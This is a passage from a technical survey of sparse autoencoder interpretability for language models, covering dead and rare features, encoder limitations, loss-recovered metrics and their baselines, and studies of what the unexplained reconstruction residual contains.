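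If that is right, the remedy is to keep features alive for longer. Anthropic's first attempt after resampling was "ghost grads", an artificial gradient for features that have stopped being active. It helped a good deal on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. Because of a bug, the method originally treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which shows how poorly anyone understood why the method worked.

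Dead features are a bigger problem in larger dictionaries. In a later Anthropic dictionary, only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive. The TopK dictionary for GPT-4 had half as many features but more live ones, because of its measures against dead features. Without such measures, features also die in TopK autoencoders, so removing the L1 penalty is not enough to prevent this.

The 2025 recipe deals with dead features in three ways. It sets each feature's bias so that about 10,000 features are active on a typical token at the start of training. In a dictionary of 100,000, each feature is then active on about a tenth of all tokens, which gives training many chances to make it useful. The recipe also raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero throughout training, and it adds a small loss for inactive features so that they still get a gradient. Anthropic found this last step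 extremely helpful.

### Features too rare to learn

A feature can also be missing because the property it represents rarely occurs in the training text. Suppose the model has a feature that is active on one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, which would contain about 8,000 examples of it, and fewer than 1% of the training batches would include one. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations, which would contain only 5 to 50.

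Even with enough examples to learn a rare feature, the autoencoder may leave it out to make room for a more common one. If features are perpendicular, adding one to the dictionary lowers the average squared error by its frequency times its squared strength. A feature with strength 5 on one token in a million lowers the error by 0.000025. A feature with strength 1 on one token in a thousand lowers it by 0.001, which is forty times as much. A dictionary with room for only one of them should therefore keep the common, weak feature. But on the few tokens where the rare feature occurs, leaving it out adds 25 to the squared error. A dictionary can therefore have a low average error and still miss the unusual properties that someone might most want to find.

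Resampling dead features can make this worse. Bricken and colleagues checked a window of tokens before resampling, and a genuine feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would be absent from that window by chance more than a third of the time. They stopped resampling after a tenth of the training run, so it could not remove a rare feature learned later. Nanda's threshold of one token in 100,000 put more rare features at risk.

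Changing the encoder or the penalty cannot supply missing examples. Larger dictionaries find rarer features, and this was still true at 131,072 features, so Bricken and colleagues thought they had not found all the features even in their one-layer model. They estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Training it might take a substantial fraction of the text used to train the language model itself.

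The OpenAI researchers found that, for GPT-4, doubling the number of features increased the tokens needed for training by a factor of about 1.6, leaving about 22% fewer tokens per feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, since the data per feature would approach zero. The curves that best fit the results also included some error that would remain at any dictionary size.

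### What a one-step encoder misses

Even a dictionary that contains every direction it needs leaves some error because of the amortisation gap, whose size depends on how many features are active together. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to recover every combination of active features grows nearly with the square of the number active for a single linear map, but roughly in proportion to it for a sparse search. A ReLU helps when features are rarely active, but the encoder still computes activations in one step instead of searching for them.

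Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the loss by replacing the trained encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds features one at a time and readjusts their strengths after each addition. It cannot guarantee the best combination, but it is much stronger than the encoder. With the same dictionary and the same number of active features, gradient pursuit preserved more of the model's predictions. The gap was large for ordinary autoencoders and much smaller for gated ones, so part of the error in the 2023 dictionaries probably came from the encoder misusing features that the dictionary already contained.

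They also found, unexpectedly, that when the search could use only 10 features per token, it did better with a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 than with one trained at an L0 of about 10. A strong sparsity penalty therefore seems to produce worse directions, even for very sparse reconstructions. Researchers who want a sparse description might do better to train with a mild penalty and remove weak features afterwards. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that this sometimes works for ReLU autoencoders.

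Some of the encoder's error comes from the shape of the ReLU. Its threshold both decides whether a feature is active and sets the point from which the encoder measures strength. This is why, in the earlier example, the encoder weights that excluded the vertical feature gave a reading of 7 for the slanted feature (0.6, 0.8) when its actual strength was 3.

A JumpReLU separates detecting a feature from measuring its strength. It outputs zero below a threshold and the full weighted sum above it. With weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.8, the slanted feature correctly reads 2 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 3. The vertical feature at strength 2 produces a sum of 1.6, which is below the threshold, so the reading is zero. However, the slanted feature at strength 1 still reads zero, and the vertical feature at strength 3 produces a false reading of 2.4.

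A gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, which may explain part of its advantage. The jump makes training harder because moving the threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses an artificial slope for values close to the threshold. Language models contain no such jumps, so the concern about encoders that are stronger than the model applies here too. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no sign of a problem, but they did not test whether the features were steps in the model's own computation.

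The limits of the encoder may also help explain why features die. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that when feature directions are similar, the correct strengths change too abruptly for a one-step encoder to track. Suppose two directions are 10 degrees apart. If an activation between them moves sideways by 0.1, one of the strengths needed to reproduce it exactly rises by almost 0.6 and the other falls by the same amount. These changes get larger as the directions get closer. An encoder that cannot track them may stop activating one of the features, and the ReLU then keeps that feature dead.

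To test this, Chaudhry and colleagues built artificial activations from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 features active at a time. When the directions were unrelated, every method worked reasonably well. When the typical cosine similarity between directions was 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, TopK autoencoders lost more than 95% of their features, while the researchers' own design lost about 41%. Their design adds a penalty on squared strengths to make the solution more stable, and reduces the L1 penalty for features that are often active.

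The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because all the methods were trained without the extra loss that normally keeps TopK features alive. Directions this similar are also an extreme case, although Bricken and colleagues did find clusters of similar directions in real dictionaries. The new design may also have a drawback. It raises the L1 penalty for features with low average activity, and by that measure a true feature that occurs once in a million tokens would look much like a useless one.

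## The loss increase when reconstructions replace activations

Squared error doesn't measure how much an imperfect reconstruction affects the language model. Both 2023 groups therefore also ran the model with reconstructions in place of the true activations and measured how much worse it predicted text. By this test, the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues preserved 79% of what the MLP block contributes to prediction, though that figure depends heavily on how you define the contribution.

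### Three runs of the model

Substitution takes three runs over the same text. The first is an ordinary run, which gives the original loss. In the second, the model computes as usual up to the chosen place. There the autoencoder encodes and decodes the activation *x* for every token, and the rest of the model continues from the reconstruction x̂ without ever receiving *x*. This gives the substituted loss. The third run puts zeros in the same place and gives the ablated loss. Then

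loss recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The denominator is the increase in loss when zeros replace the layer's activations, and the numerator is the part of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. A reconstruction that raises the loss more than zeros do would score below 0%.

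Suppose the original loss is 4.00 nats, the substituted loss is 4.21 and the ablated loss is 5.00. Ablating the layer's activations raises the loss by 1.00 nat, and replacing them with the reconstruction raises it by 0.21. The reconstruction therefore recovers 0.79 of the 1.00 nat, or 79%. These losses are invented to match the published percentage.

Replacing activations with their reconstructions is a harsher test than ablating a single feature, because it discards, on every token at once, the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Ablating a feature leaves that part in place. The increase in loss is therefore the combined effect of everything the dictionary missed or distorted.

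### The results from 2023

The 79% figure is for A/1, the dictionary with 4,096 features. Replacing the MLP activations with its reconstructions raised the one-layer model's loss by 21% as much as zeroing them would have. Bricken and colleagues add that more features or a lower L1 coefficient can reduce this increase. Their extreme example, A/5, has 131,072 features and an L1 coefficient of 0.004, and recovers 94.5%. They also describe A/0 to A/5 as a series with fixed L1 coefficients and growing dictionaries, so the improvement may come entirely from the added features. If so, using 32 times as many features cut the unrecovered share by a factor of almost four.

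Nanda's dictionary recovered about 92%, and still 91% without the ultra-rare features that made up most of it.

Cunningham and colleagues reported perplexity instead. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by

ln 40 − ln 25 = ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 nats per token.

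In other words, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 4% to 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues took this as confirmation that their dictionaries don't capture all the information in a layer's activations.

Ranking these results would be a mistake. Nanda's 92% and the 79% for A/1 are shares of different quantities, because the MLP blocks of the two models may not contribute equally to prediction. The dictionaries also differ in size and sparsity, and a dictionary can nearly always score higher by using more features per token.

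The Pythia result is harder still to compare because it comes from the residual stream. Replacing the MLP activations of a one-layer model leaves intact everything that bypasses the MLP block, including the current token and whatever the attention block has copied from earlier ones. A reconstruction of the residual stream has to preserve all of this. Cunningham and colleagues also gave no ablated loss, so the 0.47-nat increase can't be converted into a fraction of loss recovered. Suppose that zeroing the stream would have raised the loss to 10 nats, a little better than a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens. The loss recovered would then be (10 − 3.69) / (10 − 3.22), or 93%. A dictionary that raises perplexity by 60% could thus score well above A/1 on this measure.

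### How the baseline sets the score

Mean ablation, which puts in the average activation instead of zeros, usually does less harm, because the rest of the model still receives the constant part of the layer's output. If mean ablation raised the loss in the invented example to 4.50 instead of 5.00, the same reconstruction would score

(4.50 − 4.21) / (4.50 − 4.00) = 58%.

The dictionary and the model's predictions are the same in both cases. The scores differ by 21 points because zero ablation credits the autoencoder with supplying the mean activation. An autoencoder with a learned centre, b, outputs b even when no feature is active. If b were equal to the mean, an autoencoder with no features would score 50% against zero ablation in this example. The dictionary's features would account for the rise from 50% to 79%, which is 58% of the distance from 50% to a perfect score.

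In an appendix on choosing training settings, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the model with its MLP ablated may be "an especially bad baseline" and that they considered the percentage an overestimate. One reason is that training adjusted the attention block and the output weights to work alongside the MLP, and they can't readjust when it is removed. A model trained without an MLP would probably predict better than the ablated one, which would make the MLP's real contribution smaller than the measured one.

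They also trained a transformer from scratch with a small MLP and found that it reached similarly high percentages. They called these experiments ad hoc and did not show the data, but the result makes 79% seem less impressive. If a much smaller MLP can provide most of the measured benefit, then most of it is easy to achieve, and the difficult part of what the layer computes may lie in the last few percent. Bricken and colleagues expected a similar long tail for features, in which each further improvement in loss takes more and more features to explain.

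They still believed that the 79% measured something real, because ablating or activating particular features changed the predictions in the ways they expected. This is reasonable support for the claim that the model uses the features, but it supports the number less, because the experiments would have had much the same results if the score had been 58%.

Substitution also doesn't test whether people can understand the features. It uses the exact strengths that the encoder computes, so a feature that nobody can explain counts as much as one with a clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter version, in which a language model would predict each feature's strength from its written explanation and the reconstruction would use those predictions. The obvious way to do this needs one prediction per feature per token, which they estimated would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices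 for 100,000 features and a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

### Zeroing the residual stream

Zero ablation is an even weaker baseline in the residual stream. If every position holds the same vector of zeros, later layers cannot distinguish between positions, and the model makes the same prediction at every position of every text. At best that prediction could match the overall frequencies of tokens, but the model was not trained for this situation. The ablated loss is therefore very high, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* raises this objection to the earlier papers, noting that a dictionary can explain the model's behaviour very poorly and still get a high score.

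The increase in nats avoids the problem because it needs no ablated run. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a post from early 2024, reports it for all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small. The dictionaries follow the 2023 design closely, with about 25,000 features each, an L1 penalty and untied weights. The model's loss was about 3.3 with its original activations, and with reconstructions it ranged from 3.32 at the first layer to 3.57 at the last.

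These losses do not always rise with reconstruction error from layer to layer. Counting layers from 0, the layer 3 dictionary explained 97.0% of the variance and the layer 9 dictionary 92.1%, yet substitution gave a slightly higher loss at layer 3 (3.48 against 3.45). The last layer's dictionary also explained more variance than the one before it but gave a higher loss. The post treats the remaining loss as an important research target and compares the situation to sequencing DNA too unreliably to put the copy back into a bacterium.

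However, an increase of 0.2 nats is hard to judge, because it might be the difference between two nearly identical models or between two generations of models.

### The damage as lost training compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes expressing the loss increase in terms of training computation, which is easier to interpret. A language model's loss falls fairly regularly as training computation increases, so you can look up how much computation would train an ordinary model to the loss measured after substitution, then divide that by the amount used to train the original model.

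When reconstructions from OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features replaced activations in GPT-4's residual stream, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same substitution recovered 98.2% of the loss. If zeroing the stream had raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, and lowering the loss by that much at GPT-4's level takes a great deal of training.

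The measure requires a series of similar models of different sizes, to establish how loss depends on compute. OpenAI had one for GPT-4, and few outsiders do for a commercial model. For the Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount of text, a rough version is possible with the figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This paper measures the increase in loss from substitution on about 17,600 predictions per Pythia model:

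| Model | Original loss | Increase | Substituted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 4.716 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.112 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 |

When reconstructions replace its activations, the 6.9-billion-parameter model predicts slightly worse than the intact 1.4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same amount of text with roughly a fifth of the compute. The replacement therefore reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by four fifths. If zeroing the residual stream raised the larger model's loss to 10 nats, its dictionary would still score 97% on loss recovered, which would make it seem a nearly complete account of the layer.

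In the table's first row, the loss increase is 0.176 nats, much less than the 0.47 for the same model in Cunningham and colleagues' work. This difference is not a clean measure of progress since 2023. The model's original loss of 4.54 corresponds to a perplexity of 94, against 25 in the 2023 paper, so the two groups must have tested it under quite different conditions. Across all nine models in the 2026 paper, the increase ranged from 0.080 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B.

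Lost compute also has a weakness, because it is based on an average over all tokens and doesn't show which abilities the model has lost. GPT-4 with reconstructions in place of activations may retain knowledge that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never acquired, and it may fail on tokens that the smaller model would predict easily, even if the two have the same average loss.

### Training on the model's output

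In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues dropped the squared error and trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. They kept GPT-2 Small's weights fixed, replaced the activations before layer 6 with the autoencoder's output, and minimised the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after the replacement. They kept an L1 penalty to make the features sparse.

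At the same L0, this end-to-end training caused less than 45% of the loss increase of an ordinary autoencoder. Giving the ordinary kind a larger dictionary or twice the training text made no noticeable difference. The group then picked three autoencoders with similar losses for a closer comparison:

| What the autoencoder trains to match | L0 | Live features | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
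| The activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The autoencoder in the second row preserves predictions as well as the one in the first, with fewer than half as many active features. An autoencoder trained on squared error therefore seems to use many of its features to represent details of the activation that hardly affect the output. The 2023 dictionaries were trained on squared error, so they probably did the same.

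An obvious objection is that this method trains the autoencoder on the same quantity used to grade it. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of the model's performance, so researchers should optimise for that. But they also warn that the reconstruction could lead later layers to the right prediction through computations the model does not normally use, for example by exploiting a transformation that serves some other purpose. Their results support this concern. With an autoencoder trained only on predictions, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with an ordinary one, although the final predictions were equally good. Its features were also not robust across random seeds.

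The third kind of autoencoder was designed to correct this problem. Its training loss also penalizes differences between the activations at later layers and the original ones, which reduced those differences almost to the level of ordinary training. Its features were at least as interpretable as those of ordinary autoencoders. End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, partly because every step has to run the rest of the language model.

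Most of that extra computation may be unnecessary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This cut the loss increase by 20 to 50%, about as much as full end-to-end training, although it did worse for very sparse autoencoders with 20 active features per token.

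Several other small corrections, such as a low-rank adjustment to the language model's weights or a linear layer after the autoencoder, also reduced the loss. Combining them helped little more than using one. Karvonen concludes that they all correct the same easily fixed fault left by squared-error training. Even a rank-2 adjustment, which can change the autoencoder's weights along only two directions, gave more than half of the benefit.

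For the 2023 results, this suggests that part of the lost performance did not come from missing features. If the same correction worked on A/1, its unrecovered 21% would shrink to between 10.5% and 17% without a larger dictionary. But Karvonen tested later autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and a one-layer model's neurons might behave differently. Better predictions also did not always come with better features. After the extra training, ReLU autoencoders were better at isolating known concepts in single features but worse on a test of removing a misleading association from a classifier.

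### Substitution scores in 2025 and 2026

Despite the objections, zero ablation became the standard baseline. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight tests, one of which measures the loss recovered relative to zero ablation. All of these autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, where that baseline makes reconstructions look best. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the same formula, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* applies it to 1,000 held-out passages of 128 tokens.

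A shared baseline at least allows comparisons on the same model and layer. In SAEBench, autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the closest to the 2023 design, scored lowest on loss recovered. The designs' scores differed clearly when fewer than 100 features were active per token. Between 100 and 500, most designs scored about the same, but the ReLU type still scored lower.

Dictionaries that recovered more of the loss were not reliably more useful. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, recovered less of the loss than TopK autoencoders but did best on five of the eight tests, mainly those that measure whether separate concepts have separate features. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard a good balance of sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for a useful dictionary.

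SAEBench also has a score that uses KL divergence, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes as sensitive to any shift in the model's predictions. The average loss can stay the same when predictions shift. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in two places, and substitution changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3125. The average loss is 0.69 nats both before and after, because the gain in one place offsets the harm in the other. KL divergence is never negative, so the two changes cannot cancel.

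The reconstruction scores are at least consistent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four slightly different versions of one design, each from three random seeds, and checked which of 34 metrics could distinguish the versions. Only seven could with confidence, and four of those were SAEBench's core reconstruction metrics. Several of the tests meant to measure feature quality more directly ranked a different version first for each seed. This consistency is a practical reason to keep using reconstruction metrics, although it doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

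Korznikov and colleagues give evidence that high substitution scores are a poor indication of whether a dictionary's directions are right. Their soft-frozen dictionaries, whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random start, matched fully trained ReLU autoencoders on the cross-entropy and KL scores and sometimes beat them. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions did only modestly worse.

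The scale also leaves little room to distinguish the highest recent scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.997 for an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens and 0.995 for one trained on 5 million. A hundred times as much data raises the score by only 0.002, although that removes 40% of the remaining loss increase. The first autoencoder has about 1,900 active features per token and the second about 1,700. Researchers usually work with 20 to 200, so these dictionaries come close to a perfect score by giving up most of the sparsity that was supposed to make activations readable.

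## What the unexplained residual contains

The loss increase from substitution shows that the model uses some of what a dictionary leaves out, but it does not show what that is. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, listed several possible explanations for the increase. Researchers may be bad at training autoencoders, tokens may need more active features, part of the activation may be too dense for a sparse sum, or the basic assumptions may be wrong. The residual could therefore contain true features that the dictionary has not learned, structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express, or noise, meaning variation that later layers do not use. It also contains the autoencoder's errors, such as shrinkage.

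The most direct evidence about the 2023 residuals is that Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary recovered most of the loss that their main one had missed. More features could therefore probably express most of the part of the main dictionary's residual that affected the model's loss.

Most later tests used larger models, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and newer kinds of autoencoder, so their percentages do not apply to the 2023 dictionaries. The same kinds of error probably occur in the earlier dictionaries, though, because all these autoencoders rebuild activations as sparse sums of learned directions.

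### Random changes of the same size

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, found evidence that the residual is not just noise. He tested dictionaries that closely follow the 2023 design on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For each token, he ran the model once with the reconstruction and once with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence. If the residual were noise, the reconstructions should have changed the predictions no more than the random points did.

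Shrinkage did not explain the gap. When Gurnee shortened the true activations to the length of their reconstructions, without changing their direction, the predictions hardly changed. Errors on neighbouring tokens reinforcing each other, in a way that random changes do not, could not fully explain it either. When he changed the activations at only one token per passage, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much harm at that token as a random change.

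Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each and found that many did about as much harm as the average random point, while others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones. For dictionaries trained on the output of attention blocks, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee suspected that random directions might be a bad baseline, because activations do not vary equally in all directions. Suppose that they vary in only half of the dimensions and that changes in the rest have little effect on the model's output. Half of a random change's squared length then falls in dimensions that hardly matter. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change's length, so a residual of the same length that lies entirely in the half that affects the output would raise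 KL divergence twice as much. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require the model to use about 22% of the dimensions, or 170 of GPT-2 Small's 768.

One reader of the post argued that the gap might be a good sign. Later layers read the activation along particular directions, and they may treat small readings as zero to suppress interference. A random change is nearly perpendicular to all these directions, so it alters each reading only slightly, while an error made up of a few true features alters a few readings a lot. A dictionary with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would therefore do more harm than random changes. Gurnee found the argument plausible but replied that it predicts consistently greater harm, whereas his results varied from token to token.

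### A more natural baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for a better comparison by moving GPT-2 Small's activations either towards activations from other texts or towards random vectors. The random vectors had the same mean and covariance as real activations, where covariance records how much the activations vary in each direction. The predictions changed sooner when the target was a real activation. They did not test reconstructions.

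However, both kinds of movement also weaken the original activation. Moving a tenth of the way from *x* to another activation *t* gives 0.9*x* + 0.1*t*, which adds a little of *t* but also reduces every feature in *x* by 10%. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this reduction accounted for much of the effect. A fair baseline for reconstruction errors should exclude this reduction.

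They therefore took two activations from unrelated tokens, t₁ and t₂, and moved *x* in the direction t₁ − t₂. If activations are sums of true features plus a constant offset, the offset cancels and the difference is a sum of true features, some with negative strengths. In a second version, t₁ and t₂ were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Most of the excess that Gurnee had found disappeared against these baselines. At layer 6, reconstructions and the second baseline changed the predictions by nearly the same amount, regardless of the dictionary's sparsity. A gap remained at some other layers, which Lee and Heimersheim could not explain. After this work, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its result about directions.

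The residual therefore seems to lie largely in the directions along which activations normally vary, and it affects the model accordingly. It is not noise spread evenly over all dimensions. But the random vectors had almost the same effect as real activations while sharing only their mean and covariance, so the test cannot distinguish missing features from anything else that varies along the same directions.

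Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that reconstructions also have much the same effect as real activations when another activation is moved towards them. They moved an activation gradually towards a target and recorded where the model's output began to change sharply. This happened at 41.5 on their scale for reconstructions, 41.1 for real activations and 52.5 for random targets. They attribute the slightly later change for reconstructions to lost information.

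### Predicting the residual from the activation

Missing features should leave a regular pattern in the residual. For example, a dictionary with a horizontal feature but no vertical one reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 4), and (1, 2) as (1, 0), leaving (0, 2). A matrix that sets only the horizontal coordinate to zero predicts both residuals exactly from the original vectors.

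Now suppose the dictionary has both features, but its encoder sets vertical strengths below 1 to zero. The activations (3, 0) and (3, 4) leave no residual, while (3, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5). No matrix can predict all three residuals from the activations, even with a constant added, because the residual rises and then drops back to zero as the vertical strength grows.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used linear regression to find the matrix M and constant vector c that best predict the residual from the activation:

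x − x̂ ≈ Mx + c

A regression fitted to 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others typically predicted about half of the residual's variance. Across all the dictionaries tested, the share ranged from 15% to 72%, and it was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features.

The predicted error had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activation. If M had merely undone shrinkage by lengthening the reconstruction, which would have been a trivial result, the two would have pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity close to 1.

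A second regression predicted the squared length of the residual and accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance across all dictionaries, often more than 90%. A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose the missing features are perpendicular, and each always has the same strength when it is active, 3 for one and 4 for the other. When both are active, the residual is (3, 4), and its dot product with the fixed vector (3, 4) is 25. When only the first is active, the residual is (3, 0), and the dot product is 9. Both values equal the squared length exactly. With varying strengths or overlapping directions, the prediction is only approximate.

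Some tokens are also difficult for dictionaries of every size. On Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger dictionaries' errors on individual tokens quite accurately by multiplying a smaller dictionary's errors by a single number. This fits Gurnee's finding that the same tokens are difficult at different layers.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues divide the residual into linear error, the part their regression predicts, and nonlinear error, the rest. At the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. This was true for individual tokens as well as on average. At other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

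They explain this by writing an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that a few directions cannot capture. A dictionary learns the most common features but represents them imperfectly. The linear error would then consist mostly of the missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of the autoencoder's mistakes in representing the features it has learned. Only the error from missing features should shrink as the dictionary grows.

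The method was tested on data with known features. A dictionary's reconstructions were used as activations and fed back into the same dictionary with some of its features removed. Noise was added either to the input, to imitate the dense part, or to the output, to imitate the dictionary's mistakes. The estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of the mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But when random directions replaced the learned ones, the method gave misleading results even without any noise. The split is therefore reliable only if the model's true features are arranged much like the learned ones, which nobody has verified.

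Engels and colleagues then trained new sparse autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, which were about the same size. The autoencoder trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. Descriptions written by a language model predicted feature activations about five percentage points more accurately for the linear error than for the nonlinear error.

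Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. A new dictionary explains only 46% of the linear error, less than you might expect if that error were a sum of missing sparse features. The dictionary for the nonlinear error explains 41% of it with features almost as readable, which you would not expect if that error contained no features. The regression separates two parts that differ on average, but each probably contains both missing features and other error.

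Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added the linear error back to the reconstruction during substitution, the model recovered about as much lost performance as the size of that error would suggest. Adding back the nonlinear error had a similar effect, perhaps slightly weaker. This is good evidence against treating the nonlinear error as noise that later layers ignore.

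It is less clear that the nonlinear error comes from a weak encoder. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a stronger search method that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had also used. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear error. Since choosing features and their strengths better made so little difference to this error, it may come from the dictionary's directions or from the activations themselves.

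These experiments did not include the one-layer model or Pythia. The smallest Gemma 2 9B dictionary has about 16,000 features for 3,584 dimensions, or 4.6 per dimension, which is fairly close to the eight per neuron in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary. The 2023 residuals therefore plausibly have a substantial linear part too. Its share is unknown, and the stronger shrinkage in the 2023 design would also affect it.

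### Missing features in narrower subjects

Some missing features are easy to name. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features for that model had features for only about 60% of them. Larger dictionaries find rarer concepts, but the size needed grows quickly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features.

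Training a dictionary on a narrower subject takes less compute. Muhamed and colleagues started with a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B and a sample of about 9,000 tokens from physics papers. They searched a large web dataset for similar passages, collected 13.9 million tokens and continued training the dictionary on them. Its features then promoted many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the features of a dictionary given the same extra training on general text. The language model also predicted physics text better when using the specialised dictionary's reconstructions than when using the general one's.

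Muhamed and colleagues repeated the approach on Pythia-70M, one of the models from 2023. A classifier had to identify people's professions from short biographies, but its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every one right by using gender alone. They removed the features most responsible for this shortcut and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results. It was 12.5% higher with specialised dictionaries than with general ones. The general dictionaries had therefore missed or blurred distinctions that affected the model's behaviour.

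O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 only on medical text, about 50 million tokens. These explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than general dictionaries with the same number of active features. The remaining error was smaller, and regression could predict less of it, as you would expect if this training had filled in missing features. However, nearly all the text was exam questions in a uniform format. A dictionary can learn such a format quickly, so some of the improvement may have little to do with medicine.

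When no single feature matches a known property, the information may be spread across several features instead of left in the residual. Shi and colleagues describe a test on a model trained on chess games, where researchers know the position of every piece. Simple linear classifiers that read the full activations identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98, while the best single learned feature for each property scored only 0.48. But when the researchers combined several reliable features for each property, they could rebuild the board with a score of 0.85, so the dictionary had kept much of the information that seemed lost.

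### Error that levels off

If the residual consisted only of missing features, a large enough dictionary should remove nearly all of it. Researchers have tried to predict whether this would happen by fitting a curve to the errors of dictionaries of different sizes. The OpenAI researchers behind *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used a curve of this form for GPT-4:

error = a × m^(−α) + floor

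Here *m* is the number of features in the dictionary, and *a*, α and the floor all depend on how many features are active per token. As the dictionary grows, the first term approaches zero and the error approaches the floor. The researchers found a better fit with a floor than without one. They suggested that activations might contain components with denser structure, such as Gaussian noise, which a few directions cannot reproduce.

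The first term also falls slowly. For GPT-4 with 50 active features, α was 0.181, so halving the part of the error above the floor takes a dictionary with about 46 times as many features.

Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token. The curve's floor was above their estimate of the nonlinear error, so if both trends continued, some linear error would remain at any dictionary size. In their account, this remaining error would be the dense part of the activation.

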